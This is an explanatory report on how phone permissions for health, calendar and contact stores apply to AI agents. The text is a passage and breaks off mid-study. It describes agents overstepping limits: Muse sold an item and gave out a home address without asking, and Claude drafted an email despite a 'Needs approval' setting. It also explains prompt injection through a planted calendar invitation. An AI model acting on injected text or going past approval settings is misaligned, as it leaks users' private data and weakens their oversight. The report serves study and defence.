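# Permissions for AI agents that read health, calendar, contacts and other shared personal data

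## What it means to give an agent access to a shared data store

Phones and computers keep a person's health records, calendar and contacts in shared data stores. These are databases that the operating system maintains and that several apps may read or change with the user's consent. A permission is a rule, enforced by the operating system or an online service, that determines whether a program may read or change given data. Engineers designed these rules for ordinary apps, which follow steps set out in their code. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the steps, now request the same access, but they work out what to read only after the user gives them a task.

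### Why apps share stores

By default, each app on a phone runs in a sandbox, which prevents it from seeing what other apps have saved. Android assigns each app its own user ID, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) uses these IDs to keep apps apart. Google's *Application Sandbox* gives the example of app A trying to read app B's data or dial the phone without permission, which the system blocks. Similarly, according to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, each iPhone app has a home directory for its own files and can reach anything else only through services that the operating system provides.

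Sandboxes protect people by keeping apps from reading each other's data, but they also block useful sharing. A diet app, for example, can't read the weight stored in a bathroom scale's app. When Apple launched HealthKit, its shared store for health data, the engineers Tom and Rushing (2014) told developers in *Introducing HealthKit* that few health apps could exchange data and that those few needed custom code to do it. Google later built a counterpart for Android, Health Connect. Wilk (2022), a product manager at Google, said it was needed because health data was scattered across apps and devices and Android users had no central privacy controls for it. A shared store gives apps one place to read data and users one place to grant and revoke access. In an example from Google's *Learn about Health Connect*, a nutrition app reads the step count written by a fitness tracker and uses it to calculate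 the day's calories.

Calendars and contacts work the same way. Google's *Contacts Provider* describes Android's "central repository of data about people", which gathers entries from all the user's accounts and merges them, so someone who appears in two Gmail accounts and on Twitter can become a single contact. The calendar store holds a row for each event, with its title, place, description and times, and a linked table of guests. These stores are useful because they bring so much data together, but this also means that anyone who gets into one can see a lot. Health Connect, for example, can hold lab results, medications and pregnancy records alongside step counts.

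### From request to data

Suppose a restaurant app needs the user's contacts for its invite-a-friend button to work. Google's developer guide *Request runtime permissions* describes roughly the following sequence on Android.

1. Before release, the developer lists every permission the app might request in its manifest, a file that ships with the app. Here the list includes permission to read contacts.
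2. The user taps the button. Google asks developers to hold the request until a moment like this, when the user can see what it is for.
3. The app asks the system whether the user has already granted the permission. If so, no prompt appears and the app can read the contacts at once.
4. If not, the app may show a screen of its own explaining why it wants them. The system then displays its prompt. The app cannot alter that dialog, which names the permission but gives no reason for it.
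5. The user allows or refuses. Allowing is a grant: one decision that gives one program one permission. After a refusal, the app should carry on as best it can without the contacts.
6. The app sends the store a query, and the store returns the matching records.

Apple's systems also require apps to have permission to access calendars, contacts and health data. Apple's *Protecting app access to user data* notes that users can see in Settings which apps they have given access and can revoke future access.

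Permission to read a type of data can cover far more than any one query retrieves. In their HealthKit talk, Tom and Rushing showed how to build a screen with the user's latest blood sugar reading. Their code queries blood sugar samples, sorts them by date and sets a limit of one. An app with permission to read blood sugar could leave the limit off and collect the whole history. The developer's code limits what the app reads, and the user trusts the developer to have written it sensibly.

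Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave the classic account of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs. Google's *Permissions on Android* applies a similar principle, data minimization, under which apps should use only the data required for a specific task the user has invoked. For most apps that want to add a calendar event, Google's *Calendar provider overview* recommends not requesting calendar permission. Instead, the app opens the phone's own calendar with a form already filled in, the user checks and saves it, and the app never reads any entries. This approach depends on a person being there to check the form, which people use agents largely to avoid.

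### What changes when the program is an agent

Definitions of "agent" vary a good deal. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program that takes a defined set of inputs and might search a calendar, send an email or write a file. A tool call is the agent's request for a tool to return data or carry out an action.

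An agent works in a loop. An ordinary program, the runtime, puts together a text containing the user's request, some background about the user and a description of the available tools. The language model reads this text and produces either a reply or a tool call. If the model produces a call, the runtime carries it out and adds the result to the end of the text. The model then reads the longer text and produces another reply or call. The loop continues until the task is finished or the runtime reaches a limit on the number of steps.

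An ordinary app's code determines what data it needs before anyone installs it. The developer of a restaurant app knows that its invite button needs contacts, and can declare and explain that need. An agent's data needs depend on what the user asks in everyday language. "What's the capital of Peru?" needs nothing from the phone, while "am I free for lunch with Dana?" needs the calendar and possibly the contacts. Even when the task is the same, the agent may read different data each time. Pirch and colleagues point out that a "skill", a set of written instructions for some kind of task, can produce different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text.

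This disrupts the sequence above at several points. An agent's developer must declare permissions for every request a user might plausibly make. An explanatory screen can give only a general reason ("to help you with your schedule"), because the specific reason depends on a later request. The prompt must appear either at set-up, before there is a task to judge it by, or during tasks, where frequent prompts cause permission fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them. After the user grants permission, the system allows every later read of that kind, because it checks whether the app holds the permission, not what the user asked for. Least privilege limits access to what a task requires, but an agent often has no task yet when the user grants permission.

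The loop also keeps whatever a tool returns in the text that the model reads at later steps. An ordinary app that reads event times to draw a chart will not put an event's title in a text message unless a programmer built it to. In an agent, the title is still in that text when the model writes the message, and only the model's judgement or an added safeguard keeps it out of the message.

The same mixing makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that the agent mistakes for instructions. For example, a stranger might send a calendar invitation whose description tells the reader to forward the week's appointments to some address. An agent might comply, even though the user would find the request odd and delete it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that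 language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Programmers can stop SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by keeping commands and data strictly apart, but they cannot enforce that separation in a language model. The agency therefore thinks a complete cure may never come, as TechRadar reported in *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*. It prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning something with legitimate powers that an outsider can trick into using them on the outsider's behalf.

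Pirch and colleagues found some direct evidence of the problem in working software. The four widely used open-source agents they examined all fed trusted and untrusted material into one shared text. These agents run in environments the user controls and accept add-ons from third parties, so the finding does not automatically apply to the assistants that Apple or Google supply with a phone. Their more general remedy is to treat the language model much as an operating system treats an untrusted user. The runtime would sit between the model and the tools and check each call.

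### The case for broad access

An agent needs to see the calendar to reschedule a meeting and look up phone numbers to tell people about the change, so giving it as little access as possible also limits what it can do. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press report, says many people have welcomed agents such as Meta's Muse and raved about how easily they handle everyday chores like getting a dinner reservation, planning a trip, or putting an email inbox in order. The agents do better the more they know about the user, and perhaps about the user's friends, family and colleagues too. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told the agency that agents are "unprecedentedly useful". These are impressions rather than measurements, but it is easy to see why more access would make agents more useful.

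Narrow access can also cause mistakes. An agent that can read a user's work calendar but not the family one may offer a client the afternoon of a school play. The user can prevent this by checking every proposal, but then the agent saves very little effort. Similarly, people who hire a secretary seldom list which diary pages the secretary may read, because nobody can say in advance which page will matter.

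An agent's usefulness and its risk come from the same access. Rivera compared using an agent to handing someone "your keys and a to-do list", and said that both the usefulness and the risk depend on which keys. In a case Grantham-Philips described, a Toronto man named Matt Robb let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a sale without telling him and gave the buyer his home address, and the buyer turned up at night. Robb had set the permissions to "always allow", but had assumed the agent would still check with him first. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data* (2026) quotes Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert who would love the help but does not trust the agents now on sale with his email, bank details or health records. He worries that someone could take advantage of them, or that they could go beyond what their users told them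 to do.

Rivera also objected that a user's consent does not cover the other people whose data the agent can read. An agent that reads someone's inbox also reads messages from friends and family, who may never have agreed to this. A contacts list raises the same problem because it consists almost entirely of other people's details.

### "Tell people I can't make Thursday"

Suppose a user tells an agent, "tell people I can't make Thursday and find another time". The calendar entry for Thursday reads "oncology follow-up". The contacts include a manager, a sister and a client. The health store holds the related test results. The user has already given the agent permission to read all three stores, and the agent can send messages.

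| Store | What the task needs | What the agent could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | The hours of Thursday's entry, the free hours in the days after it, and perhaps the right to move or add one event | Titles, places, descriptions and guests of other events as well, with "oncology follow-up" among them |
| Contacts | A number or address for each person who has to know | Details of everyone in the user's merged address book, which may include home addresses and photos |
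| Health | On most readings of the request, nothing | The test results, and any other records the user has opened to it, such as conditions and medications |

The most revealing words in the example are in the calendar. Refusing the agent access to the health store would keep the test results from it, but "oncology follow-up" is an ordinary event title, so the agent receives it when it makes a routine query for Thursday's events. The title is then part of the text the agent uses to write to the manager.

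The request is ambiguous, even about what has to move. The user may be unable to get to the follow-up and want a new appointment, in which case the agent does need the title, because it has to contact the clinic. "People" might then mean the clinic and the sister who had offered to drive. Or the follow-up may be fixed, and it is the reason the user cannot see somebody else that day. In that case "people" might mean the manager and the client, and the sister might not be involved.

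The agent also has to decide what to tell the people it cancels on. "I can't make Thursday" is enough for anyone. But cancellations usually include a reason, so an agent trying to be helpful might add one, and the only reason it has is the title of the calendar entry. The sister may already know about the illness, but the manager and the client very likely do not, and the agent can't undo the disclosure. This could happen without any injected instructions and with every permission working as designed. It would be an accidental harm, which is harm from an agent's misreading, guess or overreach that neither the user nor an attacker intended.

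"Find another time" is just as ambiguous. It could mean suggesting a few slots, booking one, or moving whatever is in the way, and it doesn't specify how soon the new time should be. If the follow-up is the appointment to move, the test results might bear on whether it can wait three weeks, so the agent may have a legitimate reason to open the health store after all. A thoughtful human assistant who saw the word "oncology" would probably go back and ask. The agent can ask too, but because it already has permission, the operating system will let it read the results even if it doesn't.

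## How finely health, calendar and contacts access is divided

The scope of a grant is the data, operations and records it covers, and for how long. In the Thursday example, the agent could read the words "oncology follow-up" because its calendar grant covered event titles as well as event times. A user can share the times alone only if the operating system has a permission that separates them from the titles. Apple and Google both divide access to health data finely, access to contacts more coarsely, and access to calendars hardly at all.

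### The dimensions of scope

A grant can be narrow or broad in six ways.

- Data type: the kind of information it covers, such as blood sugar or sleep.
- Operation: whether the program may read entries, add them, change them or delete them.
- Records: whether it covers every entry of that type or only the ones the user picks. Some systems also divide the fields inside a record, so that an app gets someone's phone number but not their birthday.
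- History: how far back the program may read.
- Foreground or background: whether the program can use the data only while it is open on the screen, or also while the user is doing something else.
- Duration: how long the grant lasts before it runs out or the user withdraws it.

A narrow setting in one dimension does not make up for a broad one in another. An app with read-only access to a calendar can still copy ten years of appointments. An app limited to the past month of health records may still see every kind of record from that month.

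Background access and the duration of access matter more for agents than for most apps. A diet app does much of its work while the user is looking at it, but an agent asked to warn someone if their sleep gets worse has to read the health store for weeks, mostly when the user isn't looking at it.

### Health data on Apple devices

Each type of data in HealthKit has separate read and write permissions. Apple's *Protecting user privacy* gives the example of an app that can read step counts but not blood sugar. A bathroom scale's app might have permission only to write weight.

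An app can ask for many types of health data at once. According to *requestAuthorization(toShare:read:)*, Apple's documentation for the command that apps use to ask, the system then displays one form listing every type requested. The form appears again only if a later request includes a type the user has not yet decided on. Users can change their answers in Settings or in the Health app.

For a few types of record, such as glasses prescriptions, Apple has users choose which individual records an app may read. For most types, the permission covers every record. Budhraja (2026), on the blog of the health-data company Sahha, reports that iOS doesn't limit how far back an app can read. An agent that needs only last week's heart-rate data could therefore get access to many years of it.

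HealthKit has no separate permission for background reading, but encryption can limit it. When the user locks the phone, the health store is encrypted, so an app running in the background may be unable to read it until the phone is unlocked, even if the app has permission. An agent might be unable to check someone's sleep data at 3 a.m., for example. Apps can still write data while the phone is locked. HealthKit holds it temporarily and saves it to the store after the user unlocks the phone.

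### Why a refusal looks like missing data

An app can check whether the user lets it write a type of health data, but not whether the user lets it read that type. Apple's *HKAuthorizationStatus* has three possible values: the user has not decided about writing, has refused it or has allowed it. If the user has refused reading, the app's query runs normally and returns nothing from other sources, just as if no such data existed.

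Apple does this because a refusal can reveal health information. Suppose an app asks to read blood sugar and the user says no. People who have never measured their blood sugar have little reason to hide it, so a visible refusal would suggest that this user has readings, and perhaps diabetes. If the app gets an empty result whether the user refused or has no data, it learns much less. A refusal to let the app write data reveals less about the user's health, and the app needs to know about it because otherwise it would try to save data and lose it.

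An app that is refused permission to read can still read whatever it wrote itself, so the result isn't always empty. Suppose a diabetes app has saved three glucose readings and a separate glucose monitor has saved three hundred. If the user refuses the diabetes app permission to read, it can read only its own three. Those look like a short but complete history, which may be more misleading than no history.

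Apps can also sometimes guess that a user has refused access. Budhraja notes that iPhones collect step data from the first day without any app asking for it. An app that finds no steps on a phone someone carries every day has good reason to suspect a refusal.

Hiding refusals makes honest developers' work harder. In a June 2026 thread on the Apple Developer Forums, *Checking Apple Health permissions*, the developer of a workout app asked how to guide users through granting the permissions it required when it was hard to know which ones they had granted. An Apple engineer recommended explaining how the app uses health data, which may help users decide but doesn't help a developer work out why a chart is empty. An agent has the same difficulty, and may wrongly tell its user that no readings exist.

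### Health data on Android

Health Connect also has separate read and write permissions for each type of data. Google's Android Developers page *HealthPermissions* lists separate permissions for more than fifty symptoms, so a user could let an app read their headache records but not their records of memory lapses. Exercise sessions and exercise routes also have separate permissions, which is sensible because a running route can show where someone lives.

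Medical records have twelve read permissions, for categories such as lab results, medications, pregnancy and visits to health care providers. A single write permission covers all medical data.

Separate categories can still reveal the same fact. The permission for visits covers the time and place of an appointment and the name of the organization. If the user in the Thursday example shared visits but withheld lab results, the name of a cancer clinic would still reveal to the agent much of what the user wanted to keep private.

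Unlike HealthKit, Health Connect limits how far back apps can read. According to Android Developers' *Read raw data*, an app can normally read other apps' data from up to 30 days before the user first granted it a permission. The starting date is fixed, so the readable period grows over time. An app first granted a permission on January 1, 2026 could read back to December 2, 2025. If the user left the permission in place, by January 1, 2027 the app could read 395 days of records.

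Deleting the app revokes its permissions, and reinstalling it starts a new 30-day count. In Google's example, a user deletes an app on May 10 and reinstalls it on May 15, and the app can then read data back to April 15. On Android 14 and later, the limit does not apply to records the app wrote itself.

An app needs one extra permission to read older records and another to read in the background. When Google announced these permissions, Android Authority reported that the 30-day limit had stopped people from moving their full history from one health app to another. Apps also had to wait for the user to open them before syncing, or keep a notification on the screen while they worked. An agent that watches for changes over months would need both permissions.

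Neither of Health Connect's extra permissions is specific to one type of data. Once an app has the history permission, it can read old records of every type it has permission to read. Health Connect has no setting that would let a user show an agent ten years of weight measurements but only the last month of mood changes.

Apps can request a total from Health Connect, such as the number of steps in a week, instead of the individual records. But no permission on Google's list limits an app to totals, so an agent with permission to read steps could request every record.

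When an app lacks permission for a data type, HealthKit returns an empty result, but Health Connect returns an error. Health Connect also returns an error when the app asks for records older than its limit. An agent that receives the error can tell the user "I don't have access to your blood sugar", which is much better than telling them they have no readings. The drawback, which Apple was trying to avoid, is that the app can detect that the user has withheld something.

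### Calendars

Until 2023, iPhone users could give an app access to their whole calendar or none of it. Apple's *Accessing Calendar using EventKit and EventKitUI* explains that approval covered all events on all of the user's calendars, including the ones the app had not created. iOS 17 added an intermediate level, and MacRumors' *Control which apps have calendar access* lists the current options as Full Access, Add Events Only and None.

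An app with add-only access can create events but can't read any, even its own. According to Apple's *Accessing the event store*, an app that requests a list of calendars gets a single virtual calendar with no events in it. When the app creates an event, the system saves it to a real calendar that the user has chosen. This suits a cinema app that adds a booking, but an agent can't use it to find a free afternoon.

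An agent that only needs to check whether its user is free at three on Thursday still needs full calendar access, because Apple offers no read-only level. Full access lets an app create, view, edit and delete events. According to MacRumors, it also lets the app see each event's location, invitees, attachments and notes.

An app that only needs to add an event can open Apple's own event editor, which requires no calendar permission. The editor runs outside the app, so it can show the user's calendars without giving the app access to them. The app supplies a draft, and the user edits and saves it. The editor resembles the form that Google recommends to Android developers and has the same drawback for agents.

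Android has separate permissions for reading the calendar (READ_CALENDAR) and changing it (WRITE_CALENDAR). An agent could therefore ask only to read, which it cannot do on an iPhone. However, Android's settings show users a single calendar switch. Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information*, the policy for apps in its Play store, gives READ_CALENDAR as an example of a "dangerous" permission, Android's term for one that an app must request from the user while running.

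Once the user grants calendar access, the app can read every event in the calendar store in full. Neither Apple nor Google lets the user limit the permission to particular calendars or dates, so someone who keeps work and family calendars on the same phone can't give an agent only the work one.

### Choosing which contacts to share

Since iOS 18, iPhone users can grant an app full access to their contacts, grant it limited access or refuse its request. With limited access, the user picks which contacts to share and can change the selection later in Settings. Apple's *Accessing the contact store* also describes a button that developers can build into their own search screens. If the user searches for someone the app can't yet see, that person appears beside the button, and tapping the button adds them to the app's selection with no further prompt.

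Limited access restricts which people an app can see, but it does little to restrict what the app can see about them or do with their entries. The app can read, edit or delete any contact the user has shared. The user also can't share a phone number without the rest of the person's entry, except for the notes field, which apps can read only if Apple has approved them to. This exception is useful because people put all kinds of things in notes, from door codes to the names of someone's children.

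When iOS 18 introduced limited access to contacts, apps that already had full access kept it. Unlike HealthKit, the contacts store lets an app check whether it has full, limited or no access, so an agent can tell its user that it may not have access to every contact.

Android had no comparable choice until 2026. In *Contact Picker*, Walker (2026) announced a new tool for Android 17 and acknowledged that the old permission, READ_CONTACTS, often gave apps more data than they needed. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Contact Picker* describes how the replacement works.

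1. The app opens the picker and specifies the fields it wants, such as phone numbers.
2. The picker, which belongs to the system and not to the app, shows the user's contacts along with a notice of the fields that the app has requested.
3. The user selects one or more people. The default maximum is 50, and the most an app can ask for is 100.
4. The system gives the app temporary permission to read those fields for those people. A cleanup job regularly removes the picker's data once it is more than 24 hours old.

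The picker is narrower than Apple's limited access. It can share a phone number without a home address, it does not let the app change anything, and the access ends automatically. But Google expects apps to save the details as soon as they receive them, so an app can keep its copy after the access ends.

Privacy Guides' *Android 17 will include a native 'Contact Scopes' feature* (2025) compared Google's plan with a feature of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android. GrapheneOS users can restrict any existing app to certain contacts, or even to a single number for one contact. Google's picker works only in apps whose developers have built it in. Privacy Guides quoted Android Authority's warning that nothing would stop developers from continuing to ask for the whole address book.

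A picker also changes how people consent, because choosing a contact is itself the approval. But the user has to tap the contact's name on a list, which a driver who tells an agent to text Dana can't stop to do.

### Changing contacts on Android

The Android picker only handles reading. An app requests WRITE_CONTACTS to change contacts, and the same permission covers correcting one phone number and rewriting the entire address book. According to a post on the GrapheneOS forum, Android internally separates reading contacts from writing them but doesn't give users a switch for each.

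In October 2026, Google announced a plan to divide this permission. Tim (2026), in *Android 18*, quoted Google as saying that apps can make "widespread changes to contacts across the device in the background". Schenck (2026), in *Android is locking down permissions to keep apps from messing with your contacts*, described how a malicious app could replace saved details with false ones so that a scammer appears to be a member of the user's family. An agent could also damage contacts by accident, for example by merging the entries for two people called Maria Lopez.

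Under the plan, an app that needs to add or edit a few contacts will open a system editor that handles one contact at a time, and won't need the general permission. Android Developers' *Modify contacts using intents* describes an optional version that already exists, in which an app opens the phone's contacts app with an entry ready for the user to complete. The new editor is for apps built for Android 18, which Tim does not expect to reach the public until well into 2027.

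An update to Android 17 planned for late 2026 is due to add MANAGE_CONTACTS, a permission that apps can request if they change many contacts at once. Tim gives dialers and spam blockers as examples of apps that would need it, and Schenck mentions contact managers. Neither discusses agents, but an agent that tidies a whole address book would need the permission, while one that corrects a single number could use the editor.

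### Google Play's rule on broad access

From January 27, 2027 (originally October 28, 2026), Google Play will require apps that don't need broad access to contacts to use the contact picker. Google's *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives* sets out the rule, which applies to apps built for Android 17 or later. A developer who still wants READ_CONTACTS must explain in a form which features need it and why the picker isn't enough.

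This partly answers the objection that developers could ignore the picker. An app that uses contacts only to let users invite friends should normally no longer request the contacts permission. The restaurant app from the earlier example would have to use the picker for its invite button, even if it had built its own screen for choosing contacts.

Google is making many ordinary apps narrow their access to contacts, but the rule will probably change less for agents, which still have a route to the whole address book. The form has a category for "personal assistants", described as AI-driven agents that need "deep access to contacts databases". Its examples are commands that begin "Send an email to" or "Call them at". A developer must still explain why the picker isn't enough, but that is easy to do for an agent that takes spoken commands.

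The rule covers only apps in Google's store, and it exempts private apps and those that companies use to manage their employees' devices. Google's guidance on permissions with narrower alternatives covers contacts, photos and videos, but not the calendar, for which Android has no picker.

### The stores compared

The table shows what a user can control in each store. Android's contacts permission and contacts picker have separate rows because they give such different access.

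| Store | Types and operations | Which records | How far back | Background use | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthKit (Apple) | Separate read and write permissions for each type | All records of a type; the user picks individual records for a few types | No limit | No separate permission; reading may fail while the phone is locked | Until the user changes it |
| Health Connect (Android) | Separate read and write permissions for each type; one write permission for all medical records | All records of a type | 30 days before the first grant, or everything with an extra permission | Extra permission | Until the user revokes it or deletes the app |
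| Calendar (Apple) | Add events only, or full access; no read-only level | All events on all calendars | No limit | No separate permission | Until the user changes it |
| Calendar (Android) | Separate read and write permissions | All events on all calendars | No limit | No separate permission | Until the user revokes it or stops using the app for a few months |
| Contacts (Apple) | One permission to read, edit and delete | All contacts or a selection; notes need Apple's approval | Not applicable | No separate permission | Until the user changes it |
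| Contacts permission (Android) | Separate read and write permissions; a division of write access is planned | All contacts | Not applicable | No separate permission | Until the user revokes it or stops using the app for a few months |
| Contacts picker (Android) | Read only | Chosen people and requested fields | Not applicable | The user must be present to choose | Temporary, though the app can keep a copy |

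Access through the picker ends automatically, even if the user keeps using the app. Android also resets an app's calendar and contacts permissions if nobody uses the app for a few months, but an agent in regular use would keep them. In most cases, then, permission granted for one task stays in force for later ones. This matters more for an agent than for a single-purpose app, because the agent's next task may be unrelated to the one for which the user gave permission.

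### The smallest set of grants for the Thursday example

The minimum access the agent needs depends on what the user meant by "tell people I can't make Thursday and find another time". One possibility is that the medical appointment is fixed and the user wants to cancel on the manager and the client.

On an iPhone, the agent needs full calendar access to find free hours, which also lets it read event titles and delete events. For contacts, it needs only limited access to the entries for the manager and the client, but it can then edit those entries and read everything in them except the notes. It needs no health permissions.

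On Android, the grants can be smaller. The agent needs permission to read the calendar but not to change it, because it can open a form for the new event and let the user save it. The picker can supply two phone numbers and nothing else from the address book. The agent again needs no health permissions. Google Play generally lets only the default messaging, phone or assistant app request permission to send texts, so any other agent might have to draft the messages for the user to send.

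The Android version exposes less data but leaves the user more to do. They have to pick two people, save the event and perhaps send the messages. Picking the people means working out who needs to know, which is part of what they wanted the agent to do. In some cases the agent could do without contacts access. If the manager and the client had accepted invitations to meetings on Thursday, their email addresses might already be in the guest lists.

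Suppose the user can't get to the medical appointment and wants to move it. The agent needs the appointment's title, or something else that identifies the clinic, and the clinic's number. If the clinic is in the address book, limited access or the picker can provide the number. The agent may also need to message the sister who had offered a lift. It still doesn't need the test results unless the user wants it to consider whether the appointment can wait. Health Connect could then restrict the agent to lab results, by default those from no earlier than 30 days before the first grant, but not to the one relevant result.

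When the medical appointment is fixed, the most useful restriction would be a permission to see when the user is busy but not why. For Thursday, the store might return "busy from 2:00 to 3:30" and leave out the title, place and guests. Neither phone system offers this. Apple's only level that allows reading is full access, and Android's read permission includes event details. Online calendars have long let people share their busy hours with colleagues while hiding what they are doing.

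A developer could get a similar result without waiting for Apple or Google by having the agent's runtime remove everything except the times from the calendar before passing it to the language model. The model could not put "oncology follow-up" in a message to the manager, because it would never have received those words. But the app would still have permission to read the whole calendar, and the operating system would not check that the runtime removed anything. The user would have to trust the developer to build the filter and keep it in later updates.

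## How users grant access and how well they understand it

Fine-grained permissions protect people only if they understand what they are agreeing to. Consent to share data is valid when it meets four conditions similar to those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

- Informed: the person knows what the program will be able to read or do, and roughly why.
- Specific: the consent covers a particular kind of data and use, not anything the program might later find handy.
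- Free: the person can say no without losing features that don't need the data.
- Revocable: the person can change their mind later without much trouble.

Operating systems may ask for consent by listing an app's permissions at installation, showing a prompt the first time the app needs some data or every time it does, or offering a switch in settings. They can also infer permission from a user's action, such as choosing a file. Most research on how people respond covers ordinary apps, but a few studies from 2025 and 2026 cover agents.

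### Approval at installation

Before 2015, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and users had to accept the whole list or cancel the installation. This consent was barely voluntary, because someone who didn't want a game to read their contacts had to do without the game. It also wasn't specific, because it covered every later use of the data. Users generally had to delete the app to withdraw it. But the consent could have been informed, because the page named every permission.

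In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether people read and understood that page. They surveyed 308 Android users in the United States and Canada, then watched 25 people in the San Francisco area install apps on their own phones. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention security until late in the session, so that people would behave as usual. Of the 24 people whose attention they could assess, 4 looked at the permissions for a coupon app, 10 knew the list existed but ignored it, and 10 didn't know it was there. In the survey, a similar share (17.5%) said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

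Survey respondents also understood permissions poorly. Each answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. Of the 101 people asked about permission to read the calendar, 46 gave a fully correct answer, compared with 11 of the 86 asked about contacts. Most people knew that the contacts permission let an app read their contacts, but few knew that at the time it also let the app read their call history.

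The list was of some use, since one in five people in the laboratory study could describe a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority could protect other users by writing reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants read before installing. This works when an app treats all its users alike, but it would work less well for an agent, because what an agent reads depends on each user's requests. One reviewer's experience may therefore be a poor guide to anyone else's.

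### A prompt at first use

iPhones already asked for some permissions when an app first needed them, and Android adopted the same approach in 2015. The change made consent freer, because a user could refuse one permission and keep the app. It also made consent better informed, at least for the first use, because the user could see what the request was for.

Problems begin when an app uses a permission for the second time. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week. The phones recorded each time an app used a permission and sometimes took a screenshot at that moment. Afterwards, the participants looked at their screenshots, learned what data the app had accessed and said whether they would have blocked the access.

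The 36 participants in one study would have blocked 149 of the 423 data accesses they reviewed, or 35%, and 30 of them would have blocked at least one. Their most common reason was that the data seemed unrelated to the app's purpose. The questions were mainly about location, text messages and browsing history, so the 35% figure may not hold for calendars, contacts or health records.

The logs recorded apps using permissions 27 million times in that week, and in 75% of cases nothing on the phone indicated to the user that the app was running. The screen was off for 60% of all uses. Wijesekera and colleagues pointed out that a user may approve a request because it makes sense at that moment, and the app may then use the permission in situations the user never considered. This is even more likely with an agent, because its tasks vary so much.

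### Switches in settings

Users can grant access with a switch in settings before any app asks for it, and they can usually withdraw it there too. They can take their time, and turning off one permission doesn't affect the others. But they get little help in deciding, because the list shows an app's name beside a type of data without the task that might explain why the app needs it.

People can also forget what access they have granted. In macOS 15, Apple began to remind users periodically that they had let an app record the screen. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?*, an overview of privacy on Macs, reports that the reminders drew much criticism and had persistent bugs. Reminders make it easier to revoke access, but they also add to the number of prompts users see.

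Some agents have lacked a control for revoking access. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, asked for access to a folder, but the researchers found no way to revoke it within the app. New sessions started without the access, but old sessions still had it when reopened. Of 21 permission systems for agents proposed in academic work, only 6 clearly let users change or revoke a permission.

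Revoking an agent's access, even when it works, only stops the agent from reading more data. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* asks whether an assistant simply forgets what it has learned when the user revokes its access. A weather app that loses access to location has little use for last month's coordinates, but an agent that loses access to a calendar may still have last month's conversation about an appointment.

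### Access that follows from the user's own choice

macOS separates consent from intent. The user gives consent by answering a question from the system, and expresses intent by doing something that makes the permission obvious. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy*, an article on protected folders, explains what happens when someone opens a document.

1. The user chooses Open in an app's menu.
2. A separate system process displays the files. The user can see them, but the app can't.
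3. The user picks one.
4. The app can now read that file, and macOS shows no prompt, because the user has already made the decision.

On macOS, double-clicking a document or dragging it onto an app gives the app access to that document without a separate consent prompt. But a search tool has to look through every file in a folder, and users won't select each one by hand, so macOS asks them for consent to the whole folder.

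*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed a more general version of this idea. Each protected resource would supply its own buttons, called access control gadgets, for apps to place on their screens. A photo app, for example, would include the system's camera button and could take a picture when the user tapped it. Because the system would draw the button and check that a real tap had landed on it, the app couldn't fake the user's decision.

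This design comes closest to valid consent. The user starts the process and knows what they have chosen, and the access covers only that item. There is little to revoke, although the app may keep a copy. Android's contacts picker applies the same principle to an address book.

But, as with the picker, a person has to make the choice. Someone who says "tell people I can't make Thursday" has not picked an event or a contact. The request expresses an intent, but a language model has to work out what it covers and may get this wrong.

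Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though they had set the email tool to "Needs approval." The software had marked the step as needing no approval, and when the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. That is a reasonable reading of a request to write an email, but the model's interpretation replaced the approval the user had asked to give. The only way to turn this off in the settings was to block the tool. On a Mac, by contrast, the app that needs a file is separate from the process that records the user's choice.

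### Asking every time

A prompt for every action gives the most specific consent, because the user can judge each one separately. But this can require more prompts than anyone could answer. In the study by Wijesekera and colleagues, apps used location, text messages and browsing history about 213 times an hour for each person.

Permission fatigue can leave people with less control even when they get more chances to refuse. Most prompts are harmless, so approving them without reading saves time and usually does no damage. People who form this habit are likely to approve the rare harmful request too. There were signs of this in Felt and colleagues' 2012 laboratory study, where three of the ten people who knew about the permissions list but ignored it said they used to read it.

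People who use agents for programming have reported similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

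These answers are self-reported, and people may overstate how carefully they read, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. Programmers also approve different things from most phone users. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than to let it make changes. That makes sense for code, because a bad edit can break a program and reading it usually does no harm, but reading a health record may do harm. Respondents seemed aware of the difference, since 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

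### What people approve when an agent asks

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 113 United States residents from outside the software industry. Participants supervised an imaginary assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which the tasks required 11. The other 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages that no task called for. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

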